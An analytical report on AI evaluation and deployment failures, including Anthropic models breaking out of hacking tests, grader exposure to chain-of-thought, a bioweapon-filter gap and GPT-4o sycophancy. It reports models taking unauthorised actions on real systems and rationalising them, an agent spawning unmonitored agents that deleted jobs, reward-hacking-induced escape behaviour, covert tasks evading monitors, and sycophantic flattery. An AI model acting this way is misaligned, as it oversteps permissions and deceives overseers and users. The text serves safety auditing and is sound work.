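In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they mostly reasoned as if they were. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

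By the end of August, the company was blaming both its security practices and the models. The September assessment revised the July diagnosis more explicitly, attributing the models' behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

The best evidence of bias concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed individual results from its run, without context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

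Mythos 5 also did not reliably change course when it had doubts. At one point in the run, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it continued the out-of-bounds actions in roughly 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. Telling it unmistakably that the connection was real did stop it from continuing by the original route. This suggests that the false prompt contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it.

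Opus 4.7's actions are even harder to excuse as the result of a false belief, because it recognised that it had reached a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned whether it had permission.

The internal research model's behaviour also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the point at which the model had stopped, it stopped in only about 5.5% of replays. The original stop had looked like a sign of progress, but it may have been luck.

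On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot have been the cause.

There is still a reasonable case for the operational explanation. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments, and it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said the model in the January incident was "fundamentally confused about what is happening" (CBS News, *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*).

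The open connection let the models reach real organisations, but it does not explain why they carried on despite the evidence. Sealing the environment is the quicker and more certain fix, so it makes sense to do that first. However, a company that did nothing else would have learned little about how the same models might behave in a test or job that needs internet access. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

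Part of Anthropic's mistake in July was to infer what the models believed only from what they had written. It later conceded that its claims were too strong for that evidence. People who investigate human work make a similar mistake when they treat what workers say they do (work-as-disclosed) as what they actually do (work-as-done).

### Were there only three incidents?

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic in August and was dissatisfied with the reply. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, whether the companies had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

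A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Its first search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents had missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an evaluation organisation that was going to investigate independently.

The number of transcripts searched measures how much work was done, but not what was left out. Anthropic could have started from a list of every evaluation it or its partners had run, with the period and environment of each. It could then have used the list as the nuclear reviewers used their drawings, ticking off each evaluation as it found the transcripts. Any evaluation without transcripts would have stood out. The list would also have answered much of Casar's first question.

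Anthropic's second, far broader search first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then passed 9.2 million of them to a Claude model for review. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four known cases again is a useful but small test of a search. By the calculation in the first section, a search that finds all four could still miss about half of such cases (1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than cases it didn't know about.

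METR's investigation should provide a better check, because Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks and can be extended.

### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

Anthropic suspects that faults in the environments where it trains models contributed to the reckless behaviour. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, that model was willing to break out of its environment and attack outside systems, while the same model before this training was not willing to go nearly as far. The result is a good reason to check training environments as carefully as test environments, though it doesn't prove what caused the incidents.

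In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model, scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode.

Claude models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Anthropic's rule is not to show this reasoning to graders. If a grader marks a model down for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. Anyone who later checked its reasoning for signs of cheating would then find fewer, even though its behaviour had not improved.

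Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had broken this rule in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes all involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The grader could see the model's reasoning in 8% of episodes, but the reasoning may not have changed the score in all of them. A program that only checks the total in a spreadsheet would give the same score regardless of the reasoning. An AI grader that reads everything might give a different one, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the affected graders were AI models.

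The company did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, though it thought some effect was plausible. In one test of whether a model can carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error might have contributed to the rise, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models, which could explain the rise on its own.

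A grader that can read a model's reasoning when it shouldn't still returns plausible scores, so the error can easily last through several models. It also might not make the model's output noticeably odd. Other training faults are more visible. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, a habit it had picked up from tasks that did. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

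### Redwood Research's criticism

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic should have caught the error much sooner. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) Redwood points out that a separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood thinks the first of these errors should have led the company to rework its process.

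One of two checks Redwood suggests is to have someone read exactly what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. With 8% of episodes affected, this would almost certainly have turned up an example if the reader knew to look for exposed reasoning. The sample would have to cover every type of task, since a reader who looked only at software engineering tasks would have found nothing.

The second check is to change only the model's reasoning in an episode and see whether the score changes. If it does, the grader is using the reasoning. Some graders give the same episode slightly different scores each time, so the tester has to compare the change with that normal variation. This check is automatic and tests what the grader does instead of what its designer intended. But it could miss a grader that reacts only to certain things in the reasoning, such as an admission of cheating, unless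 the tester adds them.

Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks. Outsiders tend to underestimate how much time such work takes, but even if it took ten times as long, it would seem worthwhile for a fault that affected three models. Redwood admits that it is speculating about what happened inside the company, but guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure they all followed the rule.

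Redwood's criticism is narrower than its title suggests. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on chains of thought to argue that its models were safe. It also doesn't regard these errors as typical of the company's safety work. It is more worried about the same carelessness with future models, when a developer may depend on such evidence to decide whether a model is safe to use.

### A month without changes

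Anthropic traced the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations in the system that runs its training environments. By the spring, it was also creating environments faster than it could review them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments used for its production models for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system.

During the freeze, the people responsible for each environment had to test and repair it. The company also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training. Every environment and grader must now follow an agreed specification, and technical measures make it harder to expose reasoning by accident.

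A freeze is expensive, but without one the reviewers would have been checking environments that other people were still changing.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat, and it reinstated them only after repairing them. As described, the new certification applied to repaired environments, so the others depended on the original screening having been right. The figure therefore covers only environments in which Anthropic found faults, and the screening may have missed others.

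In some cases, automated monitors correctly flagged a flawed environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm, and the environment stayed in training longer than it should have.

The reviewers may have had understandable reasons. Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, and its monitor flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. (These figures are invented.)

| | Flawed environments | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are false alarms |
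|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After most repairs | 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |

As the environments improve, a larger share of the warnings are false. Reviewers who get used to dismissing them will be right more often than before, but they will also miss more of the remaining faults. The high-level alarm at Texas City had lost its value in a similar way.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise. It could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags, or slip environments with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers dismiss. It has already run a similar test on part of one of its monitors, using examples of cheating. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. That figure measures only the monitor, not whether reviewers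 act on what it finds.

Exposures continued with two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to an article by the trading platform Webull on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimates that at least 2.7% of these models' episodes were affected, and new controls are intended to bring the share below 0.1%. If this figure measures the same thing as the 8% for Mythos Preview, exposure fell by at most two-thirds. Without the dates of the affected episodes, it is unclear whether the freeze helped.

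Checking the new target will be harder than finding the original error. If 0.1% of episodes had exposed reasoning, a person who read 100 random episodes would usually see none. Redwood's second check is better suited to this because a computer can run it on every environment before training starts and again whenever someone changes the grader.

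## AI deployment checks that missed a traffic path and a behaviour

A developer that finds a fault in a training environment can repair it before releasing the model, but once the model is in use, its safeguards have to work on every route by which people reach it. For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice that one large group of users was bypassing its filters against biological weapons. In 2025, OpenAI put an update to ChatGPT through a series of checks, but none measured the behaviour that made the company withdraw the update within days.

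### Fifty thousand people without a filter

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers, programs that read a conversation and stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's contractors also talk to its models and rate their answers on separate human-feedback platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026. By then, roughly 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report.

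Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a low-level attacker. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic concedes that someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, listed safeguards that included real-time classifiers, rewards for people who found ways to defeat the classifiers, and manual vetting of any user exempt from them. But the company had exempted 50,000 people without vetting them.

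The rewards were unlikely to reveal this, because people normally try to defeat a filter where it is running. thezvi comments that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them.

### A switch that silenced its own alarm

When a classifier detects a dangerous request, it normally blocks the answer and records a flag for later review. Anthropic had a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both. The traffic from the feedback platforms had that setting on.

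Staff presumably had good reasons to want unfiltered access for their own work and to keep their experiments out of the review queue. But one setting did both, so switching off the filter also removed the evidence that it was off. Anyone who looked at the flags would have seen none from the feedback platforms, as they would have if no contractor had ever asked a dangerous question. The absence of emails about failed backups had similarly misled GitLab's staff.

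Zero flags should have looked suspicious. Anthropic's later search of the same traffic flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about 25 a week. They probably came in bursts, because people tend to red-team in organised exercises, but a month without any would still have been strange on platforms with around 400,000 exchanges a day.

The simplest remedy is to give blocking and recording separate settings, so that recording continues when somebody turns blocking off. A developer can also send a test request that the classifier should catch down each route every day, and confirm that the classifier blocks the answer and that a flag reaches the reviewers. Exemptions could also expire after 30 days. The exemption would then have come up for renewal about eleven times during the gap, and each time somebody would have had to explain why 50,000 contractors needed it.

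### What the search could miss

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent through the platforms in that period and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have been useful for either legitimate research or weapons.

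Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks, according to the summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Even if each conversation was short, one contractor could have returned to the same subject many times. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges (133 million/50,000), or roughly eight a day for eleven months. Anthropic gives a similar reason for wanting to keep more customer data for 30 days. The requests involved in developing a weapon may each look harmless and only become alarming together. A search that flags individual transcripts is weakest at detecting this pattern. Grouping the transcripts by contractor and looking at what each person had asked over several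 months would have been a better test.

The search had other blind spots:

- It covered the messages people sent. If Sonnet 5 did not also see the answers, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous reply.
- It could only cover transcripts that Anthropic had kept.
- Staff read just 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, although a red-teaming job was the cover that Anthropic thought an attacker might use. Finding nothing in 30 random transcripts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 bad ones among the 378.

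Sonnet 5's miss rate also matters, and the red-teaming exercises could be used to estimate it. Anthropic or its vendors should have records of which exercises asked contractors to seek help with biological weapons. If those exercises produced 500 transcripts with clearly harmful requests, for example, and the search flagged 350, it missed 30%. The estimate would probably be too low, because a real attacker might be harder to catch than a red-teamer, who has no reason to disguise the request from the company.

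Anthropic's conclusion is probably still right, because very few people try to build biological weapons. But the search is much better evidence against blatant misuse than against patient, careful misuse.

### Why the February rating changed

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that people with limited resources would use its models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It has since revised its estimate of the risk at that time up to low. The February report did not cover the feedback platforms as a possible route to harm.

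The company also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sensible, because a missing platform shows that whoever listed the risk surfaces had no reliable way to make the list complete. Detroit Edison drew the same inference after finding one untested wire, and widened its search.

Two other incidents in the August report support this. The Next Web reports that an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to a handful of people at its data-labelling vendors who had used a security flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it and says nobody took the model itself or reached customer data.

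In the other incident, described by ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents. One of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

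### An inventory of access paths

| Route to the model | Who used it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback platforms | About 50,000 contractors | Blocking and the recording of flags |
| API key obtained through a flaw | A few contractors | Permission, and the biological classifiers |
| Agents started by another agent | No person directly | Monitoring and permission checks |

A developer needs an inventory of every path by which people or programs reach its models, because it can't check its safeguards on a path it has forgotten. Asking each team to list the paths it knows about would probably leave out the same ones as before. It is safer to start from the machines that run the models, since every request arrives there. The developer can sort a day's requests by account, key and settings, and find an owner for each group. With 400,000 exchanges a day, the feedback platforms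 would have been hard to overlook in such a check.

The stolen key would have been harder to detect because its traffic may have looked like a vendor's ordinary work. Detecting it would have required comparing how each key was used with what its owner was supposed to be doing. The agents on the sensitive machines would have shown up only if the inventory covered employees as well as outsiders.

For each path, the inventory should say who can use it, who vetted them, which filters run, where the flags go and when someone last sent a test request. It should also give the share of traffic that is monitored. Anthropic's monitors check 25% of potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. According to ai.rud.is, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in the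 traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor samples each request independently at that rate, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one request in a run of 100 (1 − 0.998^100).

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Making the protected route the default seems more reliable than expecting staff to notice that they have inherited an old instruction.

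### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's release checks missed a change in its model's behaviour. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users and flatter them. According to OpenAI's second postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also reinforced people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

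The postmortem describes the checks that such an update goes through.

| Check | Result for this update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Experienced staff talk to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests, mostly for help given to malicious users | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Trial with a small number of users (A/B test) | Users seemed to like it |

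OpenAI also tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and has people deliberately attack the model, but only for its most advanced models and risky new products.

None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made this research part of the release process. A reviewer could have found the gap by asking, for each rule in the Model Spec, which test would fail if the model broke it.

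The user trial was a poor substitute because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. If people like being flattered, they will reward flattery in training and approve of it in the trial, so recruiting more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

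A direct test need not be expensive. The tester asks a model to judge the same essay twice, changing only whether the user claims to be proud of it or to dislike it, and counts how often the verdict changes. Suppose the old model changes its verdict in 10% of 500 pairs and the new one in 20%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9/500 + 0.2 × 0.8/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

so a ten-point rise would be very unlikely to be chance. (The percentages are invented.) This would not detect every kind of sycophancy, such as encouraging a rash decision over a long conversation, but it would have given the testers' unease a number.

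### When the testers have only a feeling

The testers had come closest to finding the fault, though they did not explicitly name sycophancy and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well and satisfied users because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

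The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. If testers feel that most updates are slightly off, a rule that any doubt blocks a release would stop nearly every update. But OpenAI could have delayed this one long enough to ask the testers for the conversations that had bothered them. A dozen examples might have been enough for someone to recognise the pattern and write a test for it.

The recovery went better. OpenAI had started the release on a Thursday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

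### Did OpenAI use the new checks?

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It said testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even if user trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports results from the new test, which scores sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

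The improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the tests used a similar scorer, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that scorer detects.

The documents are weaker evidence for the promise about blocking. A published score shows that somebody ran the test, but not whether OpenAI would have delayed the update if the result had been bad or the testers had been uneasy again. A record of OpenAI delaying an update for such a reason, including the objection and the decision, would be more convincing.

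### A missing filter and a missing test

Anthropic had a working filter, but part of its traffic never went through it. A test request sent through the feedback platforms would have exposed the gap immediately. Anthropic needed to compare its filters with the routes to its models. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and repeating its existing checks on every version of ChatGPT would not have revealed this gap. It needed to compare its tests with the behaviour it wanted.

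The faults also differed in how soon anyone would notice them. Sycophancy affected ordinary conversations, so users saw it within days. The missing filter mattered only if a contractor sought help with a weapon, and that contractor would have had no reason to report that the model had answered. A developer can't rely on complaints after release to reveal faults of this kind and has to test the safeguard directly.

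Both accounts come mainly from the companies. Their admissions are fairly credible, since neither company had much to gain by inventing an embarrassing mistake. The reassuring parts deserve more caution, especially Anthropic's finding that nobody had clearly misused the platforms. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* says that Anthropic had one of its own models review part of the report, but that part dealt with misaligned models, not weapons.

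The same is true of an outside review by METR. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an external review of the whole report, but The Next Web found that it had not done so by the time the report was published.

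Some testimony about the GPT-4o update comes from outside the official account. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times interviewed OpenAI employees and reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found the updated version too eager to validate users. That is much more specific than a feeling that something was slightly off. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's testers had largely identified the problem before the release, and the company's handling of their objection was the weaker part of the process.

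## A worked revalidation of an AI evaluation checklist and deployment runbook

Anthropic's missing filter and OpenAI's missing test were both discovered after people were already using the models. A team can look for such gaps earlier by revalidating its pre-release checklist. The company, checklist and findings in this example are invented, but many of the faults resemble ones real organisations have had.

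The company makes an AI agent that repairs customers' software. Before releasing a new version, staff test it on several hundred tasks, including hacking exercises that an outside vendor runs on sealed machines. They then give it to 1% of customers for a day before everyone else gets it. They have used the same eight-line checklist for two years without an incident. Each line was originally a claim with a box to tick, and the team has now added four columns.

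| Claim | Direct test | Evidence kept | Recheck when | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test machines have no internet access | Try to reach an outside server by every available route | Result of each attempt, with machine and time | Before every run | Infrastructure lead |
| Every task can be solved | Someone solves it using only what the agent gets | The solution and its score | A task or its target changes | Evaluation lead |
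| The grader scores correctly | Give it answers known to be right, wrong and empty | What the grader received, and its scores | The grader or the agent changes | Grading lead |
| Safety filters are on for every user | Send a harmless request that the filter should block down each access path | The block and the flag for each path | Daily, and when anyone adds a path | Safeguards lead |
| The log records every action | Perform a known series of actions and look for them in the log | The two lists side by side | A tool or the logging software changes | Monitoring lead |
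| A reviewer has approved the results | The reviewer recalculates a few results from the raw logs | Calculations and any objections | Every release | Head of safety |
| Only 1% of customers get the new version for the first 24 hours | Count the requests that each version handles | Hourly counts | Every release | Release manager |
| Staff can restore the old version in 30 minutes | Restore it under realistic load and time the work | Times, errors and final version | Quarterly, and after a major change | Operations lead |

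The owner doesn't have to run the test, but has to act if it fails.

### Finding out what the checklist depends on

The team first lists the conditions that each line depends on. For example, a test machine is not isolated if it holds login details that work on other systems, or if the server it downloads software from forwards requests to the internet. Restoring the old version works only if it is still compatible with the current database and the engineer on duty has permission to make the change.

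To keep the list manageable, the team includes only facts that would break a step if they were false. For example, the database's version number belongs on the list if the rollback script works only with that version, but not if somebody merely mentioned the number in a comment.

Staff then compare the list with the settings currently on the machines. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience with AI agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. It recommends treating the settings that isolate an agent as security-relevant code. Reviewed and versioned files show who changed a setting and when, but someone may have since altered a machine by hand, so staff also have to query the machines.

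In the example, staff also sort a day's requests by how each one reached the agent. The checklist covers two routes, the company's website and its programming interface. Staff find a third, which the sales team set up for one customer's trial and which has its filters turned off.

A colleague who did not write the checklist now follows it exactly as written on a practice copy of the system, stopping before any step that could affect customers. The author watches without helping and notes every question. The colleague gets stuck at an instruction to confirm that the results "look normal", because nobody has defined normal.

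The team replaces this instruction with a pass mark. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends setting such criteria across many runs, because an agent may do the same task differently each time. An agent that fails a task 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing a single trial, but only an 11% chance of passing ten in a row (0.8^10).

An observer also sits with the team during a real evaluation, because a practice copy can't show what people do when they are busy. Testing the isolation by hand takes 40 minutes, so staff do it on Monday and tick the box for every run that week, even though the vendor rebuilds the machines on Wednesday.

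The observer has to watch the agent's actions as well as its output. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulates a small Hong Kong investment firm whose agent was supposed to email only professional clients who had consented to marketing. A simulated manager sent up to six messages pressing for more recipients. When its instructions stated these limits, the agent searched for ineligible people in all 15 runs but emailed them in only four. Someone who reviewed only the emails would have missed the searches in the other 11 runs.

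When Voroshilov left the limits out of the instructions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. The abstract compares this with two in 15, but that figure comes from a test with only three messages. The simulation covers one invented firm and mainly one model, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The difference is still large enough for the invented company to check that its limits are in the agent's instructions, not just in a document for staff.

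### Planting a harmless fault

After looking for existing faults, the team introduces one to find out whether its checks work. Before any agent is running, an engineer opens a connection from a sealed machine to a server the company owns. The isolation test should fail and prevent the run from starting.

The test passes because the machine cannot look up an outside website's address by name, as intended. But the machine can still reach the server by its numerical address. Staff had run this test for two years without learning that it covered only one of the two routes. The team adds an attempt to connect by numerical address and repeats the exercise.

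At least two people should know about a planted fault, so they can tell it from a real emergency, and one of them has to remove it and confirm that it is gone. The fault should also be harmless if nobody catches it, which is why the engineer used the company's own server and kept the agent switched off.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. Suppose the team hides 20 faulty tasks among the sound ones, and reviewers find 14 of them along with 35 real faults. If they find real faults at the same rate, there are about

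35 / (14/20) = 50

real faults, and 15 remain. The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would leave between 5 and 41 real faults. If the planted faults were easier to spot than the accidental ones, even more remain.

Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults. Anthropic checked its safeguards against three of the incidents in which its models had entered real systems, and found that the automatic filter for dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Its pre-release tests now also include a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise, with no solution inside the permitted scope, to test how the model behaves when the setup is wrong. To learn whether staff would notice a bad setup, the company would have to plant one without telling them.

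The tools an agent uses during a test can also be faulty. In Voroshilov's pilot runs, four faults in the simulation produced believable but wrong results. For example, if the agent misspelled a field name when searching for clients, the software ignored that condition and returned the entire database. Another fault kept ineligible people out of the agent's reach, which made the agent look better behaved than it was. No failing test revealed this fault, and Voroshilov found it by asking how the simulation might be protecting the agent.

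The faults ruined 51 pilot runs. Voroshilov then wrote 15 preflight checks that must all pass before any run. The checks run the software instead of inspecting its code. For example, one requests a dataset that doesn't exist and confirms that the software reports an error. Since the checks mainly guard against faults that Voroshilov had already found, they don't replace an occasional search for new ones.

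### Changing the practice or the text

To see how the isolation line was used in the past, the team checks the logs of the 50 most recent evaluations for a test matching each tick. All 50 have a tick, but only 41 have a recorded test, and six of those tests finished after the run had started. That leaves 35 ticks (70%) supported by a valid test. The logging may have failed in the nine cases with no entry, so the team tests it before accusing anyone of skipping the test.

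The team then decides how to resolve each mismatch. Some engineers repeat the connection test at the end of a run, which the checklist doesn't require. The repeat test can reveal a connection that opened partway through, so the team adds it to the checklist. For the Monday ticks, the practice has to change. Reminding staff would leave them with the same 40-minute job, so the company automates the test and prevents a run from starting without a fresh pass.

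The checklist requires a staged release to stay at 1% of customers for 24 hours, but staff have been moving on after four. Suppose the agent handles 500,000 requests a day and a new fault affects one request in 10,000. The 1% stage then has about an 8% chance of including an affected request in four hours, compared with 39% in 24 hours. The shortcut weakens the check, but even the full 24 hours would probably miss this fault.

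A 95% chance of the fault appearing would require about 30,000 requests, which takes six days at 1% of traffic or a little over 14 hours at 10%. The 10% stage is quicker, but more requests reach a faulty version while staff decide whether to stop. The team rewrites the rule to specify a number of requests instead of hours. Somebody must also be able to recognise the fault, since a filter that fails silently could affect all 30,000 requests without prompting a complaint.

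Restoring the old version takes 25 minutes on the practice copy but 70 under realistic load. The team should immediately change "30 minutes" to "70 minutes" so that nobody relies on the wrong figure. Whether 70 minutes is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad version could do in that time. The test also has to confirm that the old version is handling requests. Du and colleagues similarly warn against treating a request to cancel an operation as proof that the operation has stopped.

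Finally, the owners re-certify their lines separately, because a single signature for the whole checklist would hide a failure on one line. For each line, the company records who did the test, what failed, and which versions of the agent, tools and vendor's environment the test covered. If the company decides that 70 minutes is too long, the rollback line stays uncertified until engineers shorten the rollback, even if the other seven lines pass.

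### When to check again

A calendar trigger starts a recheck on a fixed date, while a change trigger starts one when something relevant changes. The company needs both. Suppose faults arise at random and a quarterly check finds them all, so that each lasts 45 days on average. If known changes cause 80% of the faults, and staff test for them immediately after each change, the average falls to nine days (20% of 45). The quarterly check is still needed to find the other faults, such as those caused when a vendor changes a setting without telling anyone.

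| Change | Lines to recheck first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Isolation, grader, filters | It may find a way out or a way to cheat that earlier models missed |
| New tool | Isolation, logging | The tool may have its own network connection, or act without leaving a record |
| New vendor | Isolation, solvable tasks, logging | The two companies may have different ideas of who does what |
| New access path | Filters, logging, staged release | Requests may bypass controls on the older paths |

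Staff may forget to recheck after a change, so it is better for the system that makes the change to trigger the recheck automatically. For example, the software that issues access keys could keep a new key inactive until a test request sent with it has been blocked and flagged. This would have prevented the sales team's trial customer from going unfiltered.

A new model may also behave differently in ways that none of the eight lines covers. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, propose giving successive versions of a model the same 15 prompts to detect unintended changes. They also want testers to compare a calm version of a situation with one in which the user flatters the agent or disputes a correct answer. The difference would show how easily the agent gives in to the user, which OpenAI's release tests did not measure in 2025.

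Fifteen prompts are few enough to repeat after every model change, but they can easily miss less common problems. A behaviour that appears in 5% of answers has a 46% chance of appearing in none of the 15 (0.95^15). Brennan and Cheong's results are preliminary, and their main test compared characters built on the same model.

### How many past runs to read

Reading a random sample of past runs is a good way to find common faults. If a fault affects a share p of runs, the chance that n random runs include at least one affected run is

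1 − (1 − p)^n

The error that exposed a Claude model's reasoning to graders affected about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research suggested reading 100 random episodes, which would have included at least one affected episode with probability 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%. If the error had affected 0.01% of episodes, the probability would have been about 1%.

Rare faults quickly make this impractical. Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests found intrusions into real systems in six of 141,006 runs. The chance that a random 1,000 runs would have included at least one of the six is about

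1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 4%

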